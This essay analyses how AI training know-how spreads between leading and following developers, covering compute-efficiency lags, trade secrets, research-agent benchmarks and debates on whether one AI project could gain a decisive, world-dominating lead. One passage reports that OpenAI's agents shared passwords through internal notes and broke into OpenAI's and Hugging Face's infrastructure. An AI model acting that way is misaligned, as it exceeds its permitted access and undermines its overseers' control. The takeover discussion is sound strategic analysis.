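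Cheaper training lets more developers afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each developer get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The leading developer benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone, so it keeps advancing while others reach its earlier level.

Suppose that efficiency rises sixfold a year, everyone has the same methods, and nobody's budget changes. Suppose also that some capability needs 5,000 units of computing at today's efficiency.

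| Year | Leader (1,000 units) | Second company (100 units) | Small laboratory (1 unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 600 | 6 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 3,600 | 36 |
| 3 | 216,000 | 21,600 | 216 |
| 4 | 1,296,000 | 129,600 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 7,776,000 | 777,600 | 7,776 |

The leader has the capability by year 1, the second company by year 3 and the small laboratory by year 5. In year 5, the leader has the equivalent of nearly 8 million units, still a thousand times as much as the laboratory.

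The wait can be calculated directly. If the leader has *R* times a follower's computing power, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *k* each year, and the follower learns each new method *d* years after the leader, then

lag = log *R* / log *k* + *d* years.

The first term is the wait for affordable computing, and the second is the wait for know-how. For the rival that knows everything, *d* is zero.

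Estimates of *k* vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, against about 3 in a well-known study of earlier years. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high figures depend on a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which later models could easily undercut. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the rival that knows everything would wait as follows:

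| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with a tenth of the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 6 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 months |

Open models have trailed by four to eight months since late 2025, which is shorter than most of these waits. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, since a threefold saving in compute would cut the 15-month wait to 8 months. If the follower also doubled its computing power each year, the wait would fall to 6 months.

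Ignorance of the methods can therefore explain very little of the observed lag. With a 60-fold yearly fall instead, the same calculation implies that the followers waited 3 months for computing and could have spent up to 5 more months learning the methods. These numbers are rough, and the followers' final training runs may be closer in size to the leaders' than their total budgets are. Still, the estimates make it hard to believe that undiscovered secrets are the main thing holding the followers back.

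In practice, the lead can grow or shrink. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than others. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433m in all of 2023. Leaders also keep many efficiency gains to themselves, which raises *d*. But the lead shrinks on some tasks because performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can no longer do this noticeably better than a student.

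### Are a few lines of code worth $100 million?

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubt that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". Their main evidence is that open models are not far behind those companies' models, even though the open models' developers have less computing power and worse data. They acknowledge in a footnote that distillation makes these developers' methods look better than they are.

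The same essay estimates that access to one company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a personal guess by someone who already hears a lot of industry gossip. It concerns information useful for making AI safe, which the writers think depends little on training details. A competitor trying to build a model would value different information.

Buck and Anders name some secrets that did matter. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1, so OpenAI's real lead in reasoning models may have been 14 months rather than four.

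Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that such secrets are numerous and valuable. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and asked the government to help protect them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He had an interest in making the secrets sound valuable, but his company also acts as if they are. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, released a report on the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This weakened a report meant to reassure the public,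 which a company would be unlikely to accept for the sake of secrets it thought worthless.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Take a trick that cuts the computing needed for any job by 10 per cent. At Anthropic's rate of spending, it would save up to $1bn every quarter. A follower with a tenth of the budget would save $100m, which is still a lot for a few lines of code. But if methods improve sixfold a year, a 10 per cent saving brings the follower forward by only

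log(1 / 0.9) / log 6 = 0.059 years,

or about three weeks. A thief would need a whole collection of such tricks, or one very large idea, to change places with the leader.

### Anthropic's claim about algorithms

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This seems to contradict the study of 809 models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single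 training run.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he does not have their figures. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that the company did not disclose which algorithms made the difference or how much each contributed. Rivals therefore learned that better methods exist, but not what they are.

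"Most" also allows exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Much of the contradiction comes from reasoning models. The study's best model, GPT-4.5, was a very large pretraining run, and o1 was not in the main sample. 机器之心 gives both models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

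| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's measure | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other models but scored below o1, which OpenAI had built on a base model that predicted text no better than GPT-4o's. The extra 15 points came from reinforcement learning. A study that leaves out reasoning models will miss the largest recent gain from a new method and credit scale with a larger share of the remaining gains.

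Both findings also depend on which uses of computing one counts. Kaplan is referring to the training run that produces a finished model, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from computing the company did earlier. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecasts on a model in which investment in compute also improves algorithms.

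Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple version of the same idea,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With equal staff and a tenth of the research computing, a follower would improve its methods at 10^−0.45, or 35 per cent, of the leader's rate. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as many researchers. A rival that starts with all the leader's methods would therefore fall behind quickly unless it could also do the research that replaces them. If the leader's methods become six times as efficient in a year, the rival's, improving at 35 per cent of that rate, will become 1.9 times as efficient. By the end of the year, the rival's methods will be about a third as efficient as the leader's.

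Open models have kept up much better than that, improving almost 90% as fast as the leaders. Either the formula gives too much weight to computing power, or followers owe much of their progress to other people's work, which they get through papers, hiring, leaks and copied outputs. The second explanation fits the record of how followers learned to build reasoning models, and is what we would expect if know-how spreads.

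Some methods are also less useful to a developer with small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design used in DeepSeek-V3 in which each token passes through only part of the network. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. A laboratory that obtained the secret and tried it at the smaller size would see a 10 per cent gain and might reasonably decide not to pursue it.

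## Do AI systems that do research spread know-how or widen the lead?

A more experienced team might have known to try that design at several sizes before giving up on it. Laboratories used to get this judgement by practising or by hiring people who had it. They can now get some of it from AI systems that do research, which complicates the prediction. Sutskever assumed that a release would show what is possible without revealing the method. But a system that can write training code, run it and work out why it failed does some of the building itself. A company that has such a system has some of the know-how, even if none of its staff could do the same work.

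However, a model's training data includes published papers and public code but not its developer's unpublished methods, unless the developer added internal records. Its users therefore get general skill at training models, but not the particular techniques used to build that model. A company that has downloaded the weights keeps this skill, while one that pays for access loses it when the service ends.

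### How much a hint is worth

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could turn a hint into working code. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run it and try again. The tasks came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3, in 21 successive records.

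For 19 of these records, the researchers gave agents the previous record-holder's code and asked them to make it faster. Some agents got no hint. Others got pseudocode (an outline of the new program's steps), a description in prose, a short paper about the change, or a combination. The score was

fraction of speedup recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent managed 9, it scored 50 per cent. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent. The table gives the averages with hints, as ranges across five ways of organising the agent's search:

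| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

For o3-mini, the pseudocode helped about twice as much as the description, and the short paper often hardly helped at all. A paper is the kind of hint that rivals usually get, so these agents were in much the same position as Collins's laser builders. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted the complicated change and introduced bugs. One record relied on a software module that the models may never have seen, but their scores for that record fell slightly when the researchers gave them the module's documentation.

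The agents did even worse when they had to build on their own work. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60 per cent of the first speedup, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. A recipe contains many steps that depend on one another, so a follower with these agents would still have needed good engineers.

### What agents could do by 2026

AI agents soon improved at the easiest kind of reproduction, in which they have the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

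AI agents have also begun to improve training methods without being told how. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), its settings and the starting weights. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. Together, the agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, or 73 days on one eight-chip machine.

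Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that in August the company repeated the exercise with 18 models and cut off their internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 564 of the 690 steps between them, or 82 per cent of the gap.

| Model | Weights | Gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Time taken |
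|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 13% | 20% | 1.8 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 12% | 12% | 1.1 days |

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, who measured minutes, took one record at a time and ran each agent for about 10 hours on average. These percentages are also noisy, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8 percentage points, after a day. Agents did much worse in another speedrun test mentioned by Prime Intellect. With 2.7 days and no internet, they recovered under 10 per cent of five months of human progress.

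The most useful finding for the spread of know-how is that some models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. Nearly all of them found the same promising ideas, but the weaker ones rejected an idea after a single trial, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique this way. The stronger models repeated doubtful trials and went back to discarded ideas when the rest of the program had changed. This skill made the biggest difference in the search example, and it is close to what the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian visitor. Kimi K3 has some of this skill, and the model comes as a file.

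None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. That may matter less to a follower than it sounds, because the human contestants mostly didn't either. By March 2026 the humans had made the original speedrun 31 times as fast. By one classification of the records, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made it 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3 times and new inventions 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions account for about a seventh of the progress.

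Results on post-training are similar. PostTrainBench gives an agent an open model, one chip and ten hours to improve it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that the best score rose from 9.9 per cent in September 2025 to 23.2 the following March, and then to 41.8 with Fable 5. Locus, a research program from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7 with Opus 5, which scored 34.1 by itself. Locus narrowly passed the human baseline of 51.1, scoring 51.6, in a variant of the test that allowed more than 4,000 hours of chip time.

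All these tests use models far smaller than frontier models, and the agents may have read about some of the answers in training. But ideas from small models can carry over to large ones. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### What followers gain

Research agents make each trial cheaper. In an experiment at Anthropic, nine agents closed 97 per cent of the gap on a research problem for about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A small laboratory could afford the same experiment if it had access to an equally good model.

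Agents also supply skills that a follower would otherwise have to hire people for, such as engineering expertise, which was the second-biggest obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3. Even research taste, which seemed hard to steal, may be becoming something a company can rent. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to try next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

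An agent also leaves a log of every command it ran and every result it got, whereas Collins's laser builders could not list everything they knew. Prime Intellect published the logs of its runs, including the written reasoning of the open-weight models. Newcomers can study these logs, and a developer can train its own model on them. Unlike distillation from ordinary answers, such training could give the follower's model some skill at building models, which is much closer to know-how.

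All of this brings a follower up to the level of the published field. Agents that mostly find and combine known techniques can work out a leader's secret if it is such a combination, as many probably are. They would help less with a new idea of the sort Sutskever had in mind.

### What leaders gain

The leaders can use better agents, and can run more of them. The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic gave a follower with equal staff and a tenth of the research computing 35 per cent of the leader's rate of progress in methods. But if agents do the research, labour also depends on computing power, and the follower has a tenth of both:

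0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45 = 0.1.

It would then improve its methods at a tenth of the leader's rate. This is an extreme case, since people still do or direct most of the work, and followers have so far done much better than the formula implies. But the speedrun results, in which Fable 5 doubled its score between the first day and the ninth, suggest that extra computing keeps producing gains.

The leader also gets to use each model first, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. A six-week head start mattered little when a new model was mainly a better chatbot, but it matters more now that the model helps to build its successor.

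Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, which is one level below full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. That copy rated over 90 per cent of the work as at least a collaboration with AI, and none as fully autonomous. Claude's grading of its own contribution is weak evidence for the exact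 share, but the rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact of the grading.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of progress had doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It found that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

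Followers can use AI assistants too, so only part of this speedup adds to Anthropic's lead. That part comes from how much better its internal models are than those its rivals can get, and running them on many more chips multiplies the advantage.

Agents may also reduce the number of people who could take a secret elsewhere. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Hiring managers increasingly wanted judgement and autonomy rather than technical expertise. If this continues, fewer junior engineers may learn the craft at a leading company and take it to a smaller one. The study doesn't show that fewer people now know Anthropic's methods, though, and a fast-growing company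 can hire a smaller share of juniors and still employ more of them.

### Progress that stays inside one company

A company could go further and keep its best research system to itself. It could fund the work by selling weaker models while a few senior researchers directed thousands of agents. Agents can't leave for a competitor or discuss their work at parties, and their owner can log everything they do and erase their memories, which would be unacceptable with human staff. The spread that Sutskever predicted starts with a release. Without one, outsiders would have no proof that such a system could be built and no product to question or copy.

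A company that wanted to keep an AI researcher secret and unreleased would face several obstacles. Investors usually want to see a product before they contribute billions, and satellites can photograph data centres. Developers may need customers' use of a model to improve it. Employees could talk, although the public might dismiss their warnings as more AI hype. Two or three companies would probably build such a system at about the same time, and each would have a reason to release something to win customers from the others.

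Agents can't be relied on to keep secrets, either. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had shared passwords and techniques through notes left on an internal server. Clark recounts that they broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and then into Hugging Face's. Nothing in that account suggests that training secrets escaped, but if a company gives thousands of agents access to its methods, any of them could leak those methods.

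Complete secrecy therefore looks unlikely, but partial secrecy already exists. The public knows that Anthropic's research has sped up but has not seen most of METR's key evidence for why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators check figures on its pace from inside the company. The public would then learn how fast the company was moving without rivals learning how to keep up.

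### How to tell which effect is stronger

The obvious test is whether the lag in months grows or shrinks, but it can point the wrong way. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch index, and a follower half a year behind gains 12.6. Research agents then double the leader's pace. The table shows what happens if they double the follower's pace too, raise it by half, or leave it unchanged:

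| Effect on the follower's pace | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 7 points, 6 months | 8.4 points, 3.6 months | 9.8 points, 4.2 months |
| Rises by half | 7 points, 6 months | 11.6 points, 5.0 months | 16.1 points, 6.9 months |
| No change | 7 points, 6 months | 14.7 points, 6.6 months | 22.4 points, 9.6 months |

In the middle row, from the start, the leader is pulling away, yet the lag shrinks for more than four months, to about 4.4 months, before it begins to grow. This happens because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at its old, slower pace. A widening lead shows up sooner in the gap in points. By that measure, followers had not obviously lost ground by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out about 5 points behind the best closed model, compared with the 8 points Epoch AI had reported in May. But the scores are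 uncertain by two or three points, and one strong release can hide a trend.

Comparing growth rates would also help show whether research agents widen the lead. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Taken at face value, this means that Anthropic has gained more from research agents than the rest of the field has, which fits the argument that they help leaders most. But METR said the difference could also be due to measurement, because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

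Testing the agents directly would separate the effects better. If evaluators gave a leader's unreleased model and the best open model the same training problem and the same chips, the difference in results would show how much the leader gains from the model alone. Repeating the test with ten times the chips would show how much it gains from extra computing power. In Prime Intellect's test, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol and lost only to Fable 5 and Opus 5. Fable 5 had come out at most seven weeks before K3, so among the models tested, the open-weight lag in this kind of research was under two months. This favours the followers, since K3's lag on the Epoch index is four or five months. However, the test did not include unreleased models, which matter most to the argument that AI research systems widen the lead.

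Evaluators could also check whether agents can rediscover a secret. They could take an open model trained before DeepSeek revealed how high it had set the cap on updates for R1, give the model the original R1 report, and see whether it finds the problem and a fix. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team needed about two months. If an agent could do it in a few days, and could rediscover larger secrets as quickly, a leader's unpublished methods would protect its lead for much less time than they do now.

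## What does the speed of spread mean for competition and safety?

A six-month lead can be a minor commercial advantage or enough to dominate everyone else, depending on how fast AI is improving. The lead is also roughly how long the rest of the world has to prepare before a dangerous new capability becomes widely available.

People argued about such leads long before anyone could measure one. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, on whether one project could improve its AI so quickly, and share so little, that it would overtake the rest of the world.

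### Do insights stay inside one project?

In *Dreams of Autarky* (2008), one of his posts in the debate, Hanson argued that a lone AI team would not outgrow the world economy, because advances in each part of a real economy depend on advances in all the others. He compared the idea to other small groups that futurists like to imagine needing nobody else, such as self-sufficient space colonies.

Yudkowsky replied in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that the AI programs of the time were too different to exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that each form their own concept of an apple, and build further ideas on it, cannot simply read each other's thoughts. Improvements to the programs would be just as hard to trade. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with a different design, so the improvement and everything that followed from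 it would probably stay with the AI that made it.

Hanson answered that most technologies start in many styles and then converge on one, as cars did after the early steam-powered models. Once AI developers shared a basic design, he expected them to compete mainly by accumulating know-how and data, with leaks narrowing the gaps between them. He thought the dispute depended on how powerful new design insights are and how quickly one team can find them. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million (2²⁰) times as effective. Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he saw no sign in AI research of such a series of discoveries.

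Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with two comparisons. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. But our ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzees. In the two extreme futures he described, AI projects resemble either separate species or trading countries. The last column of the table compares these futures with the situation in late 2026.

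| | One project pulls ahead | The whole field advances together | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade freely | Similar, since most leading models are transformers |
| Secrecy | Leaders keep most of their research secret | Few innovations stay secret | Mixed, since American leaders publish little and DeepSeek publishes a lot |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many | A few leaders and several close followers |
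| Source of improvements | Mostly the AI itself | Mostly other projects | People, with growing help from AI |
| Small leads | Grow into a gulf | Shrink as laggards catch up | Fairly stable in months |

Yudkowsky still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought an AI that improved itself would gain enormously from each improvement. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after someone found it, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. Even a seven-day lead could become impossible to close. But he had noticed that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code, which persuaded him to take Hanson's scenario more seriously.

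Readers who have since scored the debate generally think Hanson did better on sharing. Designs converged much as he expected, and a better way of training transformers is useful to nearly every developer. He was also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind as capable as a person's. But Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought was a promising route to AI.

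Methods of building models have spread between companies much as Hanson expected. What a particular model has learned spreads less easily, and mostly as a whole file or through distillation. Some readers dispute the verdict on sharing, and they have a point about this second kind. Developers usually train each new model afresh instead of importing what another company's model has learned, and averaging the weights of two language models generally works only if both started from the same weights.

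The short lags of recent years also favour Hanson, but they don't settle the matter. Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that could do AI research as well as people can and would then improve itself without them, and no company has reported such a system.

Hanson restated his case in a 2016 book, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He compared the idea of a small team secretly building an all-conquering AI to a comic book plot, and listed 15 reasons to doubt it. He argued, for example, that new designs had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, and that most progress does not come from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his summary suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed. Several of the 15 reasons concern the human brain or economic growth in general,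 so they are little help in judging how long a company can keep a secret.

### When is a lead of a few months decisive?

Suppose we measure a developer's capability by how much useful research its AI systems can do in a day. If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's advantage is

2^(*L*/*D*).

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
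|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.19 times | 80 months |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 40 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 20 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 10 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

If capability doubles every two years, the leader does in five days what takes the follower six, a gap that is unlikely to decide the competition. If it doubles every month, the leader does in a day what takes the follower two months.

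Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made a similar argument from history. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the change brought by AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes have leads that long. He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it tried.

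He imagined a leader whose one-year advantage falls to six months through leaks and sales, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. By his own 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

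Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that public research produces 90 useful ideas a year, and that the leading company finds another 10 a year and keeps them secret. If the company has already hoarded 270 ideas, a follower that relies on public research would need three years to gain that many.

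Then everything speeds up tenfold, so public research produces 900 ideas a year and the leader finds 100. After a year the leader's hoard has grown to 370 ideas, but the follower now needs only

370 / 900 = 0.41 years,

or about five months, to gain as many. The lead has grown in ideas and shrunk from 36 months to five. At the old pace, a 30-year lead would have been 2,700 ideas. Adding 100 a year, the leader would need 24 years to get there.

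The 64-fold advantage from monthly doubling therefore requires the follower to stay six months behind while progress accelerates. That would happen if neither company learned anything from the other. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from shared research, which he likens to a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

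Kokotajlo still thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the important research itself could probably gain a decisive lead. With the numbers above, it would find 300 secret ideas a year and reach 2,700 in about eight years. For this to happen in the few years he has in mind, the secret ideas would have to speed up the company's own research considerably. Research agents might do this if the company kept the best ones to itself.

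A company that hoards its ideas might also run short of money. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind had lost its parent company about a billion dollars a year without any trouble. Few investors could cover Anthropic's computing costs of nearly $10bn a quarter as easily. But an AI company can keep its ideas secret and still earn revenue, because it can sell access to a model without teaching its customers how to build one. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far ahead of the others, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might gain control of a government instead of fighting one, for example by using its AI for lobbying.

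### Why do companies keep inventing things that rivals will copy?

Fast imitation can make a discovery unprofitable. Suppose a new capability costs $500m to develop and sells for two years. It earns its developer $100m a month until a rival matches it, and $10m a month after that. If the rival takes *L* months, the profit in millions of dollars is

100*L* + 10(24 − *L*) − 500 = 90*L* − 260.

A lag of six months gives a profit of $280m, and a lag of two months gives a loss of $80m. The company breaks even at just under three months. If it expected rivals to catch up sooner than that, it would not do the work, even if customers would benefit greatly.

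Leading companies have sharply increased their spending even though rivals kept catching up within months. One reason is that a rival that understands a new method may still lack the chips to serve many customers with it. The leader can also use each discovery to help develop the next one.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, mentions another reason companies do original research, which is to build the skill they need to keep up with everyone else's. Economists call this skill absorptive capacity. DeepSeek could follow o1 so quickly because it had already developed its own reinforcement learning method. A company that stopped doing research and waited for others' discoveries would save money at first but gradually lose the ability to copy them.

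Secrecy makes *L* longer, which protects the reward for discovery, but it also makes rivals suspicious. In *Total Tech Wars*, another post from the 2008 debate, Hanson pointed out that every new technology has winners and losers, so people can always choose to see it as a war. Once a large enough group does, the others may have to act as if they are in one. He thought governments were especially prone to this, since they had wasted a lot of money on technological races and tended to exaggerate the benefits of coming first.

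Yudkowsky answered that whether fear alone can create such a race depends on the technology:

- If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares anything.
- If progress is steeper, a company that hoards its discoveries can pull away, but sharing keeps everyone close together. Only here can people bring about a winner-take-all race by expecting one.
- If progress comes in sudden leaps, a company can share everything until it makes one decisive discovery, then stop sharing and dominate the rest.

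He placed AI in the last group. If he is right, an agreement to share research would give little protection, because each member would have to trust the others not to hold anything back. So far AI has looked more like one of the first two groups, since followers have stayed fairly close behind the leaders even though the leaders hide most of their methods.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a rival to know which of these situations it is in. OpenAI may have been 14 months ahead in reasoning models when outsiders saw a four-month gap. A company or government that fears it is in the worst one will hurry, and may even attack. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns of "first-strike instability", in which the prospect of one AI project taking over gives others a reason to attack first. The essay concludes that people should keep such a takeover from ever looking plausible.

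More openness would ease the suspicion, but it could intensify the race in another way. Suppose the leader needs four months to test a new system for dangerous behaviour. With a six-month lead, it can run the tests and still release first. If publishing its work has cut that lead to one month, it will fall behind while it tests. Bostrom concludes that openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives, so that a developer could win only by giving up any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. He judges the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he sees both short-term and long-term benefits in openness about safety measures and developers' goals.

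When he wrote this, the leading developers still published most of their work. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that open-source methods seemed to be gaining ground as late as 2017. The leading American developers have since become much more secretive, so suspicion is now probably a greater danger for them than giving away too much. For a company like DeepSeek, giving away too much may be the greater danger.

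In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson proposed that competing projects buy shares in each other, so that each would gain something if another won. A company with a stake in its rival has less reason to skip its own safety tests, and neither has to reveal its methods. However, competition authorities might object, and shares are worth little to someone who expects the winner to ignore property rights.

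### How much time does the first developer have?

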